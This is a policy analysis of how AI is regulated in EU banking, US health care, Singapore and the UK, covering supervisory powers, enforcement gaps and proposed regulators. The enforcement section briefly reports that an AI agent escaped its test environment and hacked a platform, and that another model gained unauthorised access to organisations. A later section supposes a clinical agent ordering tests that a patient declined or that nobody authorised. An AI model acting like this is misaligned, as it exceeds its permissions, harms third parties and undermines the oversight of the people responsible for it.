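A systemic risk here is an EU-wide danger from the abilities of the most capable models. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, about six times the most it could pay in total daily penalties under DORA, the EU's law on the financial sector's technology suppliers.

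The European Commission has powers over AI models that no bank supervisor can match. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), the machines it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. Evaluators can also make the developer turn off logs that would record what they tested. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

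These powers began on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The rules for high-risk uses were due to start the same day, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

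| Date | What starts to apply | Changed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models | No |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers | No |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers' duties for models released before August 2025 | No |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring | Yes, originally 2 August 2026 |
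| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Yes, originally 2 August 2027 |

For sixteen months, the AI Office can fine a developer, but a bank supervisor has no duties for high-risk systems to enforce under the Act. During that period, the supervisor has to deal with an unfair credit-scoring tool under banking, consumer and equality law.

A system that a bank puts into use before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model with the developer's next version would count as such a change. If it doesn't, the delay could let a bank that launches its tool in November 2027 avoid those rules for years.

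### A bank finds that its credit-scoring tool is unfair

Suppose a Spanish bank buys access to a general-purpose model and uses it to build a tool that reads loan applications and scores the applicants. The bank launches the tool in January 2028, when the high-risk rules apply in full. The bank then runs the tool on several thousand old loans that customers repaid. The tool would have refused 12% of the customers from one ethnic minority and 6% of everyone else.

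To run this test, the bank needs data on ethnic background, which EU data protection law normally forbids it to process. The AI Act made an exception for companies that build high-risk systems and need such data to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended the exception to companies that only use such systems, and to model developers. The exception applies only where the data is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

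The bank's first step is to find out whether the model is the cause. It can remove names and addresses from the files and run them again, or try another developer's model. It can also read what the developer has disclosed. Article 53 requires the developer to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties. A detailed list sets out what this must include, such as the model's intended tasks and the origin of its training data. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the list does not explicitly mention bias, though they think the general duty arguably requires developers to assess and disclose some of it. A developer could still reply that it never tested how its model treats Spanish loan applicants. A bank that thinks the information falls short can complain to the AI Office.

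Whatever the cause, the bank has to correct the tool. It built the tool and put it into use, so it counts as the "provider", whose duties include checking its data for bias. If the refusals break equality law, the bank must also report them to its supervisor as a serious incident, normally within 15 days.

The supervisor can demand full access to the tool's documentation and to the data that the bank used to develop and test it. It can see the source code only if other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient and it needs the code to judge whether the tool meets the rules. These rights apply to the tool's provider, which is the bank, and the bank does not have the developer's training data or internal test results.

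If the supervisor cannot finish its investigation without that information, it can ask the AI Office for it. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, it must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. It then sends a reasoned request, and the AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the tool breaks the rules. American examiners have no such option. The main weakness of this procedure is that the AI Office decides what is relevant, although the supervisor knows more about lending. The AI Office may also have little to pass on. Developers of the most capable models send it a safety report on each one if they have signed the Act's voluntary code of practice, but those reports deal with dangers such as loss of control and are unlikely to discuss loans.

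The supervisor can order the bank to correct the tool or stop using it, but it can't order the developer to change the model. Only the Commission has powers over models, and it would struggle to use them here. It can make a developer meet its duties on documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data, but none of these requires a model to be fair. It can also require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but unfair treatment is not among the risks that developers must always address, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. Unequal refusals at one Spanish bank would hardly qualify as a systemic risk. Recalling the model would take it away from every customer in the EU, which would be out of proportion to the problem.

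So the bank would probably have to work around the flaw or buy another model, and the flaw would remain for the model's other users. The argument for a systemic risk would be stronger if supervisors in several countries found the same pattern at dozens of banks. The AI Office is well placed to notice this because all their requests would go to it.

### If the developer sells the finished tool

Now suppose the developer builds the credit-scoring tool on its own model, and the bank buys it ready to use. The developer is then the tool's provider. Article 75 gives the AI Office sole authority over providers whose system runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. An exception covers financial institutions that provide such systems, but the developer is not one. The bank is only a user of the tool, and its supervisor still oversees that use.

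| Who builds the tool | Who oversees the tool's provider | Who oversees the bank's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, on a bought model | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| A software company, on a bought model | Financial supervisor, on the most natural reading of Article 74 | Financial supervisor |
| The developer, on its own model | AI Office | Financial supervisor |
| The bank, on a general-purpose model that it trained itself | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |

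The AI Office oversees the underlying model in all four cases. In the second row, Article 74 extends supervisors' legal reach because it covers high-risk systems that banks use as well as those they supply. This would let a bank supervisor demand documents and test data from a software company it does not license.

The change of authority in the third row makes the unfairness easier to correct at the source. The finished tool is a high-risk system, so the developer itself now has to check its data for bias and meet accuracy standards. If the tool fails, the AI Office can order the developer to fix it. In such cases, the Omnibus lets the Office enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records, appoint outside experts, make the developer's commitments legally binding, and impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The developer might satisfy the order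 by adjusting only the tool, but it also controls the model and can change whichever works better.

The same model could treat the same applicants unfairly whether the developer or a bank built the tool, but an authority could order the developer to correct the problem only if the developer had built the tool. A developer that prefers to avoid the duties of a high-risk provider can therefore sell access to the model alone and let banks build the tools.

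The bank supervisor also loses some control. If it suspects that the finished tool breaks the rules, it has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The developer reports incidents to the AI Office too, which must then inform the authority in the country where the developer or its EU representative is based. If that country is Ireland, Article 75 doesn't require anyone to tell the Spanish supervisor, which would hear from its own bank if the bank had noticed the problem.

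A bank can also become a provider without building an AI system. If it buys a general assistant meant for office work and uses it to score loan applicants, the bank has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. The Act then treats the bank as the provider, and responsibility for oversight returns to the bank's supervisor.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than thirty companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and summaries of training data.

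Two incidents that summer made the safety requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One difficulty is that most of its duties concern models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agent was still being tested. In September a Commission spokesman had said that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

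These requests show that the AI Office can ask a developer questions that financial supervisors had no power to ask under DORA. But the Office did not learn of the problem through its own monitoring. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Staffing is a constraint. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, but many of them work on matters such as robotics and research policy. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Gardhouse and colleagues compare basic pay for senior technical staff:

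| Employer | Yearly pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a private organisation that evaluates models | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | 241,000–422,000, and sometimes more |

A public body cannot match the last two rows, but the British figures suggest it could do better than the first row. The AI Office can hire outside experts for evaluations, and the Omnibus now requires it to have "adequate resources", though the amount still depends on the EU's budget. Gardhouse and colleagues also found no clear plan for how it will obtain the computing power that serious tests need. The EU has brought scarce experts together, but it has too few of them to evaluate many models in depth while answering questions from supervisors in 27 countries.

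Those countries are further behind. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for market surveillance, 高 reports, although the deadline was August 2025. The delay matters less in finance than elsewhere, because the Act assigns market surveillance to the existing financial supervisor by default. But requests to investigate a developer's finished tool have to go through the single contact point, so a bank supervisor in a country without one could not send them properly.

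### The complaint about supervisory chaos

Soon after the EU agreed on the Act, the Risk.net article *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks* reported warnings that the Commission's new role could bring it into conflict with the ECB and other financial supervisors, which already examined banks' AI as part of their work on model risk.

The Act limits this overlap by making financial supervisors responsible for most high-risk systems at the firms they supervise. Some overlap remains in the eurozone, where the ECB directly supervises the largest banks but the Act gives the surveillance role to national authorities. Those authorities should report to the ECB anything they find that may matter for a bank's soundness. Even then, the ECB might want a bank to keep a variable in an AI tool because it predicts defaults well, while the national authority might want the variable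 removed because it disadvantages a minority.

The main reply to the complaint is that banks already do most of what the Act requires. The European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU bank supervisors, compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. The Act also lets banks meet some duties through existing rules, for example by counting their internal governance towards the required quality management system. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* cautions, however, that a bank that satisfies its banking supervisor does not automatically comply with the Act. The banking authority also noted that the Act has no such provision for human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity, even though financial law already has extensive requirements in those areas.

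"Chaos" therefore looks like too strong a word. Banks face some duplicated work, but the same supervisor will often check both sets of rules. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit duties that overlap with equally strict product safety law, and it could have reduced duplication for banks further by extending that power to banking law. Nobody can test the arrangement on a real credit-scoring case before December 2027.

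Inconsistency between supervisors may be the more lasting problem. An opinion piece in The Recursive gives the hypothetical example of two large banks that use the same model to detect money laundering. One bank's supervisors focus on its dependence on the developer, while the other's focus on how staff check the results, so the banks face different demands for similar systems. Such differences would exist even without the AI Act. The piece proposes a common method of assessment and no new rules. A common method would also make it easier to compare findings and spot an error that several banks share.

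### AI agents and the limits of fixed categories

Gardhouse and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the Act's design suits conventional software but fits AI agents badly. The Act ties risk to a distinct product whose purpose the provider sets in advance, and it divides duties among a fixed set of companies. But the danger from an agent depends heavily on its tools and permissions, which can change long after the agent is classified.

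An invoice-paying agent would rank near the top of the American OCC's risk scale, but it is not high-risk under the EU AI Act because making payments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include a simple tool that scores applicants for small loans. If a bank later lets its customer-service agent raise credit limits, the agent may move into the high-risk category, but only if someone at the bank realises that it has started to judge creditworthiness. Even specialists find it hard to decide which category applies. In one expert study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, nearly 40% of 106 AI uses could not be classified with confidence.

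The Act also places duties on a fixed set of companies, which leaves out others that can contribute to a failure. Suppose the payment agent looks up suppliers' bank details through an outside service, and the service returns a false account number. That service is neither the model's developer nor the agent's provider, so the Act leaves it mostly to private contracts. The developer, the agent's provider and the bank each hold part of the record, and none of them can reconstruct the whole event alone. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that a single body, such as the AI Office, collect the information companies already report under the Act. They also want authorities to monitor how agents behave in use, because much of the reporting happens before a product reaches the market.

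This criticism applies less to banks than to most other users of agents. A bank supervisor oversees the whole firm and can question a dangerous payment agent under banking law or DORA, whatever category the AI Act puts it in. A firm without such a supervisor may face few specific checks on an agent that falls outside the Act's list. The AI Office cannot fill that gap by itself because it oversees the model and sometimes the finished product, but seldom the company that decides what the agent is allowed to do.

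## Health care, where supervisors lack bank-style powers

No single supervisor can question a US hospital about all the software it runs, as a bank's supervisor can. Several bodies share the work.

| Body | What it oversees | How it learns of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Makers of drugs and medical devices | Reviews products before sale, inspects manufacturers, collects reports of harm |
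| Office for Civil Rights, in the federal health department | Privacy and security of patients' data | Investigates complaints and breaches, with occasional audits |
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services | Hospitals that treat patients on public insurance | Relies on state agencies and private accreditors, who usually visit about every three years |
| State governments | Hospitals, doctors and insurers, through licences | Varies by state |

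The FDA's powers are roughly the reverse of a bank supervisor's, because it can keep a medical device off the market but does not supervise the hospitals that use it.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse, a company that passes bills and payments between hospitals and insurers. It checks a hospital's claim, converts it to the insurer's format, sends it on and returns the answer. Pharmacies use its network to find out what an insurer will cover while the customer waits at the counter.

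Hospitals prefer a clearinghouse with links to many insurers, so larger clearinghouses have an advantage. Change also grew through mergers, combining in 2017 with most of the technology business of McKesson, a drug distributor. UnitedHealth, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought Change in 2022 for about $13 billion, including debt. The Justice Department had sued to stop the deal on competition grounds and lost. By the time of the sale, Change was handling about 15 billion transactions a year.

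In February 2024 criminals got into Change Healthcare's network through a remote-access portal that required a password but no second proof of identity. They copied data for nine days, then locked Change's systems with ransomware, according to CyberInsider's *Change Healthcare revises breach impact to 192.7 million individuals*. UnitedHealth disconnected the systems and paid a $22 million ransom, but disruption lasted for months because thousands of organisations relied on Change for payments and prescriptions (Krebs on Security, 2024).

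The American Hospital Association, a trade group, surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March. Of these, 94% reported financial harm, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. Direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment, were reported by 74%. UnitedHealth lent hospitals and doctors about $9 billion to keep them going, and Medicare advanced more than $3 billion.

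It took much longer to find out how many people's data the criminals had stolen, and for seventeen months the authorities depended on UnitedHealth's own count. The company's chief executive told Congress in May 2024 that a third of Americans might be affected, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The company's estimate reached 100 million that October. Its final figure, in July 2025, was about 192.7 million (more than half the population), according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*. The HIPAA Journal adds that this may be slightly too high, since Change could not remove every duplicate.

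The Office for Civil Rights had authority over Change throughout, because the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies directly to clearinghouses. Its authority was clearer than the authority bank regulators had over Amazon when Capital One lost its data. But the office had no examiners who visited regularly, and the health department's inspector general found in November 2024 that its past audits had checked only 8 of 180 requirements. The office was responsible for protecting patients' data, but no agency was responsible for asking how hospitals would get paid if Change stopped working.

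An examiner who visited Change every year would very probably have asked about the missing second login check, as bank examiners routinely do. Capital One, however, had regular examinations and still misconfigured its firewall. Examinations would have made Change's weakness more likely to be caught, but they would not have given hospitals a second clearinghouse to switch to.

Little changed in the two years after the attack. The Office for Civil Rights opened an investigation in March 2024 but had announced no penalty by the time Change finished counting the people affected. HIPAA caps fines at about $2 million a year for repeated violations of the same requirement, a small fraction of what Capital One paid. Nebraska has sued Change, and The HIPAA Journal reports that a court let the case proceed. In December 2024 the health department proposed to require a second login check and encryption,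 and to make suppliers tell their customers within 24 hours of activating their emergency plans. A year later it had not finalized the rules. Banks' suppliers have had a comparable duty to notify their customers since 2022.

### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

A health regulator could at least investigate Change. A company that sells a general-purpose model may be outside device law altogether, because US law treats a product as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Regulators judge intent largely by how the company describes and sells the product. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* could not imagine the FDA ever regulating ChatGPT itself, but thought the agency would oversee a similar product sold to clinicians for diagnosis.

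Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 by excluding some "clinical decision support" software, which helps professionals decide about a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the four criteria for the exclusion. In short, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that person independently review the basis for its recommendations. One model can therefore have a different legal status in each product that contains it:

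| What the company sells | Who uses it | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|---|
| A general assistant | A doctor who asks it about a patient | Not a device |
| A tool that writes appointment letters | Hospital office staff | Not a device |
| A tool that suggests treatments and gives its reasons | Doctors | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| A tool that diagnoses an illness | Patients at home | Device |
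| A tool that drafts reports on chest X-rays | Radiologists | Device |

If the model tends to confuse two drugs with similar names, the error could appear in the first, third and fourth products, but the FDA would oversee only the fourth. The agency would also not know about most patients who ask a chatbot for help. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they had used one for mental health.

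In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional, according to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). This is reasonable when only one treatment makes sense and the doctor can see why. But it makes the doctor's review the main safeguard, and a language model can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer. A bank examiner can test whether loan officers really review a model's refusals, but no federal health agency routinely tests whether doctors on a ward really review a model's recommendations.

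### What the FDA proposes for generative AI

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, MedTech Dive reported. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. The agency therefore has long experience with AI that reads scans, but much less with generative tools that any doctor can use in a browser.

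In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments. It would rank a product's risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, much as the OCC tells bank examiners to. Testing is harder because the range of possible questions and answers may be too large for the FDA's usual methods, according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

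Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an assessment that the FDA is considering, modelled on how doctors qualify. The device would first undergo benchmark tests of its medical knowledge, safety and communication. The maker would then confirm the results with real patients' information. One way is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside a clinic's normal work without affecting anyone's care. Riskier devices might need a full clinical study.

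All of this applies to the finished device. Its maker must show that the device is safe, even if another company trained the model inside, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the device maker may not know how the developer trained the model, what its limits are or when it will change. Banks have the same problem with the models they buy.

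The FDA's suggested remedy is a "Foundation Model Device Master File". A developer would send the agency confidential information about its model, and any device maker with the developer's permission could refer to the file in its own application. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc of Morrison Foerster compared this to a gel capsule maker showing the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company that buys the capsules. One file could serve dozens of devices, which is more efficient than having each device maker question the developer. But filing would be voluntary, so a developer with an embarrassing test result could choose not to file. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use.

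Updates are also difficult to oversee. A device maker can agree with the FDA in advance on certain changes and how it will check them, so that it does not need a new application for each one. This works well when the maker retrains its own model, but it can hardly plan for a change that an outside developer has not announced. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes.

The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A current pilot partly does this by exempting participants from authorisation before sale while they collect data on real patients. One participant, Limbic, offers therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. This approach makes sense for software that keeps changing, but somebody has to do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told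 MedTech Dive that leading academic hospitals scrutinise their AI tools closely and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. A small rural hospital is unlikely to have the staff for this, and the FDA has no examiners who return to check.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best able to evaluate the devices. Like the banks that want closer supervision of their core providers, hospitals and doctors would benefit from passing this work on. A hospital can't see how a model was trained, but it decides what staff use the model for, so it can't hand over all the responsibility.

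Covington warns that formal policy could be years away, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued key guidance only years later. The agency also received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The new paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

Staff cuts may slow it further. In March 2025 the health department said it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it promised to spare reviewers and inspectors. A month earlier the agency had dismissed staff at its device centre, including some who worked on AI, and then asked many of them to return. The cuts alone don't show how many FDA staff can assess a language model today. If the agency wants to test such models as hospitals test doctors, it will need more staff with that skill or will have to rely on the independent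 testers that the discussion paper also suggests.

### Singapore's guidance on the model itself

Singapore's health ministry and its Health Sciences Authority, which regulates devices, published new guidelines on AI in health care on 10 March 2026. The guidelines set out separate responsibilities for developers, the health care organisations that deploy AI and the professionals who use it, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MOH and HSA launch refreshed AI in Healthcare Guidelines* (2026).

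In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found three provisions in Singapore's health guidance that treat the general-purpose model itself as something to evaluate. The only other sector-specific provision in their sample that did so was a British one on market competition. The advantage is that evaluation can begin before anyone builds a medical product on the model. A tendency to confuse two drugs, for example, would matter whatever the developer's stated purpose for the model.

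None of these provisions is enforceable, so a developer can refuse to cooperate without breaking any rule. Schwab and colleagues argue that guidance from financial supervisors often carries more weight because a firm that ignores it can expect the supervisor to raise the matter at their next contact. Singapore's ministry licenses hospitals and could create some of the same pressure by asking them which model evaluations they relied on. The hospitals would then have to get the answers from developers, as banks do now.

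### An agent that follows the rules and orders the wrong test

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical product, MedScan AI, that reads chest X-rays with a specialised model trained on 2.5 million images. The surrounding software fetches the patient's notes, drafts a report and a referral, and stores earlier findings. At an Indian clinic with no doctor on duty, it also books follow-up visits and orders laboratory tests by itself for certain low-risk cases.

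India's device rules cover the product, its data protection law covers at least some handling of patient records, and national ethics guidelines cover AI in medical research and care. The MedScan agent can comply with all of them, but none settles whether it may order a test without a doctor or requires a record of why it did. The agent might book a test for a patient whose notes say she declines further testing, or an update might lead it to order tests for conditions nobody authorised it to act on. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that the rules would not have prevented these mistakes or ensured that they were recorded.

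They call such a system "compliant yet ungoverned". They apply the test to six sets of rules, including the EU's AI Act and US law, and find that four contain nothing on what an agent may do on someone's behalf. The scores are their own reading of the law, and "ungoverned" is a little too strong, since they accept that a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis might be able to sue the maker, a negligent doctor or the state health department. A lawsuit comes after the harm, though, while the OCC's examiners can question a bank about an agent beforehand, and most of their questions would work just as well in a clinic.

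### Which bank powers would help

| Power that bank supervisors have | Nearest equivalent in US health care | How much it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the firm regularly | Accreditation visits about every three years, mostly about care | **Some:** it would show what AI staff use, but there are about 6,000 hospitals |
| Examine a supplier's services | Investigations and rare audits of companies that handle patient data | **A lot:** one visit could cover thousands of hospitals |
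| Ask many firms the same question at once | No routine equivalent | **A lot:** it could reveal shared suppliers and shared errors |
| Order a firm to fix a weakness before anyone is harmed | Strong for devices, patchy for other software | **Some:** mainly for agents that act without a doctor |

The power to examine suppliers would be the most valuable. A health version of the 1962 law on bank suppliers could cover clearinghouses and the companies that make patient record software, through which many hospitals will get their AI. Congress could give the health department that power without paying for an examiner in every hospital. Inspectors could then ask these suppliers the same questions about AI that bank examiners can already ask core providers. The law would probably not cover how the model was trained, as the banking law seems not to.

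Asking many hospitals the same question costs even less. The health department could have accreditors collect a list of each hospital's AI tools and the models inside them. It could also send the same fictional patient cases to twenty hospitals and see whether their tools make the same mistake. This test suits medicine better than lending because specialists can often agree on the right diagnosis.

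The FDA has leverage over model developers that bank supervisors lack, because it decides whether a medical device can go on sale. It could refuse to authorise a device unless the developer of the model inside had filed a master file, although it has not settled whether its current powers go that far. Developers that want medical customers would then have a strong reason to file one. This would still not cover a doctor who puts a patient's symptoms into an ordinary chatbot. Only the hospital is in a position to notice that, and hospital inspectors would have to start asking about it.

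## The British proposals for a single AI regulator and the record of such bodies

In autumn 2026, two British parliamentary committees called for a regulator that would oversee AI itself. Britain has at least 13 regulators with AI in their remit but none dedicated to it, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* notes. They include Ofcom, which covers communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in every industry.

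British governments of both main parties have relied on existing regulators to oversee AI. In May 2024 MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee endorsed this approach in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, but worried about the regulators' resources. The Labour government that took office that July agreed that developers of the most powerful models needed binding rules. It also promised to give the AI Security Institute a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still telling Parliament that existing regulators should deal with most AI "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). More than two years after taking office, the government had introduced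 no AI bill.

### The human rights committee's case

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, made the first call for a new regulator on 14 September 2026 in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, it found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators each tackling some of the harms and nobody coordinating their work.

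The equality regulator told the committee about an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the company's facial recognition software failed to recognise him. The software was worse at recognising black faces. He had no clear way to complain except by going to court, which he could afford only because the equality regulator supported him.

The committee also objected that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or keep dangerous ones off the market. This is true of general-purpose models and most products that contain them, but many medical devices need approval before sale, whether or not they contain AI.

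The committee's third complaint was that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot risks or prevent harm. Banks and hospitals are often in this position.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants an AI bill that would impose stricter duties on riskier systems. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Every company in the supply chain would have to look for and prevent unacceptable risks, according to its role. The bill would ban some uses, along with any AI powerful enough to cause widespread harm and escape human control.

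The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposes a single independent body to enforce all this. The body would monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. It would also be the central place to raise concerns, which would have helped the driver.

The committee's announcement did not explain how the new body would divide its work with sector regulators. Most of the jobs it lists could be done alongside theirs, but prior approval would be harder to combine with their work. Suppose a mortgage lender wants to use a language model to assess applicants, and the law treats this as high-risk. The lender would need approval from an AI regulator that knows little about mortgages, and would then answer to the FCA for the results. If the tool treated borrowers unfairly, the lender could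 cite the approval in its defence. Britain could avoid this, much as the EU does, by letting the AI regulator assess the model and leaving its use in lending to the FCA.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. The comparison works for the industry's size and potential harm, but less well for testing. A medicines regulator tests whether a drug is safe and effective for a stated illness, while a general-purpose model has no single stated use. An AI regulator could still test tendencies that matter in almost every use, such as how often a model invents facts or cheats on a task, but it could not determine in advance how the model will treat a particular lender's mortgage applicants.

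### Ten gaps and a power to halt deployment

The second committee focused on developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes an opening hearing on 13 October at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered questions immediately afterwards.

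Five weeks later, on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Most of these gaps matter mainly at stages where sector supervisors have no powers.

| Stage | Gaps the committee identified | What a sector supervisor can usually do now |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains and tests a model | No legal right of access to models; weak controls on training, containment and internal use; too little protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |
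| The developer decides whether to release it | No agreed limits on acceptable harm; no required safety evidence; no independent check of safety claims; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo | Nothing, unless the product needs approval, as many medical devices do |
| Firms and the public use it | No duty on developers to report incidents; no power to restrict or halt deployment; poor routes to compensation | Question its own firms, and make them fix a product or stop using it |

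The AI Security Institute works in the first two stages, but only with the developers' consent. The committee praised its work but noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also doesn't settle what happens when the Institute thinks a model is less safe than its developer does. The committee therefore wants a legal right of access to models, a power to halt deployment, and a regulator separate from the Institute.

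The Institute depends on developers' cooperation and on attracting scarce experts. The committee wants to protect both, which is a good reason to keep the Institute separate from the regulator. A developer's engineers may speak less openly to people who could stop their product. But a separate regulator would need its own experts to decide when to halt a deployment, and it would recruit them from the same small group as the Institute. If it relied on the Institute's tests instead, developers would soon treat the Institute as part of the regulator.

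Sector supervisors would lose little under this proposal, since they would still oversee their firms while the new regulator dealt with developers, but it is less certain that the proposal would help them. Much of the committee's concern is about cyber-attacks, misuse and loss of control, and a regulator set up to prevent those would have little reason to check whether a model understates the debts of self-employed borrowers. A bank supervisor that suspected such a flaw would need a right to request a test or information, similar to the limited right that EU supervisors have through the AI Office.

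A British regulator's power would also be limited because, as the committee acknowledges, companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The regulator could stop such a company from selling a model in Britain, but not from training it. It also could not recall an open-weight model, since anyone may already have a copy. The MPs expect cheap open-weight models from China to spread through the economy, so the power to halt deployment may be weakest over the models that British firms can adopt most easily.

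The two committees' proposals could fit into one law, but they would produce different regulators. The human rights committee wants a body that covers AI from design to everyday use, in every industry. The business committee's regulator would need far fewer staff because it would mostly deal with a small number of developers. According to an MLex report, the Treasury Committee called for a third route in January, which would bring AI firms that are critical to finance under the financial regulators.

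### What the regulators said they lacked

The Joint Committee on Human Rights had questioned three of the existing regulators on 4 February 2026. Their answers, in the uncorrected transcript, do not fully support either side.

Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said money was one of the commission's biggest problems. It received £17.1 million in 2012, which was then the minimum it needed for its legal duties, and its budget had not changed since. Stephenson described this as a 35% cut over ten years, during which the commission also took on new work such as gender pay gap reporting. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its spending review but never did so with the commission.

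On discrimination, Stephenson said the difficulty was "less about powers" than capacity. The commission can already examine the data behind an AI system it suspects of discriminating. But each investigation takes time and expertise that the commission may not have on a frozen budget, and a new AI regulator would not change that without new money.

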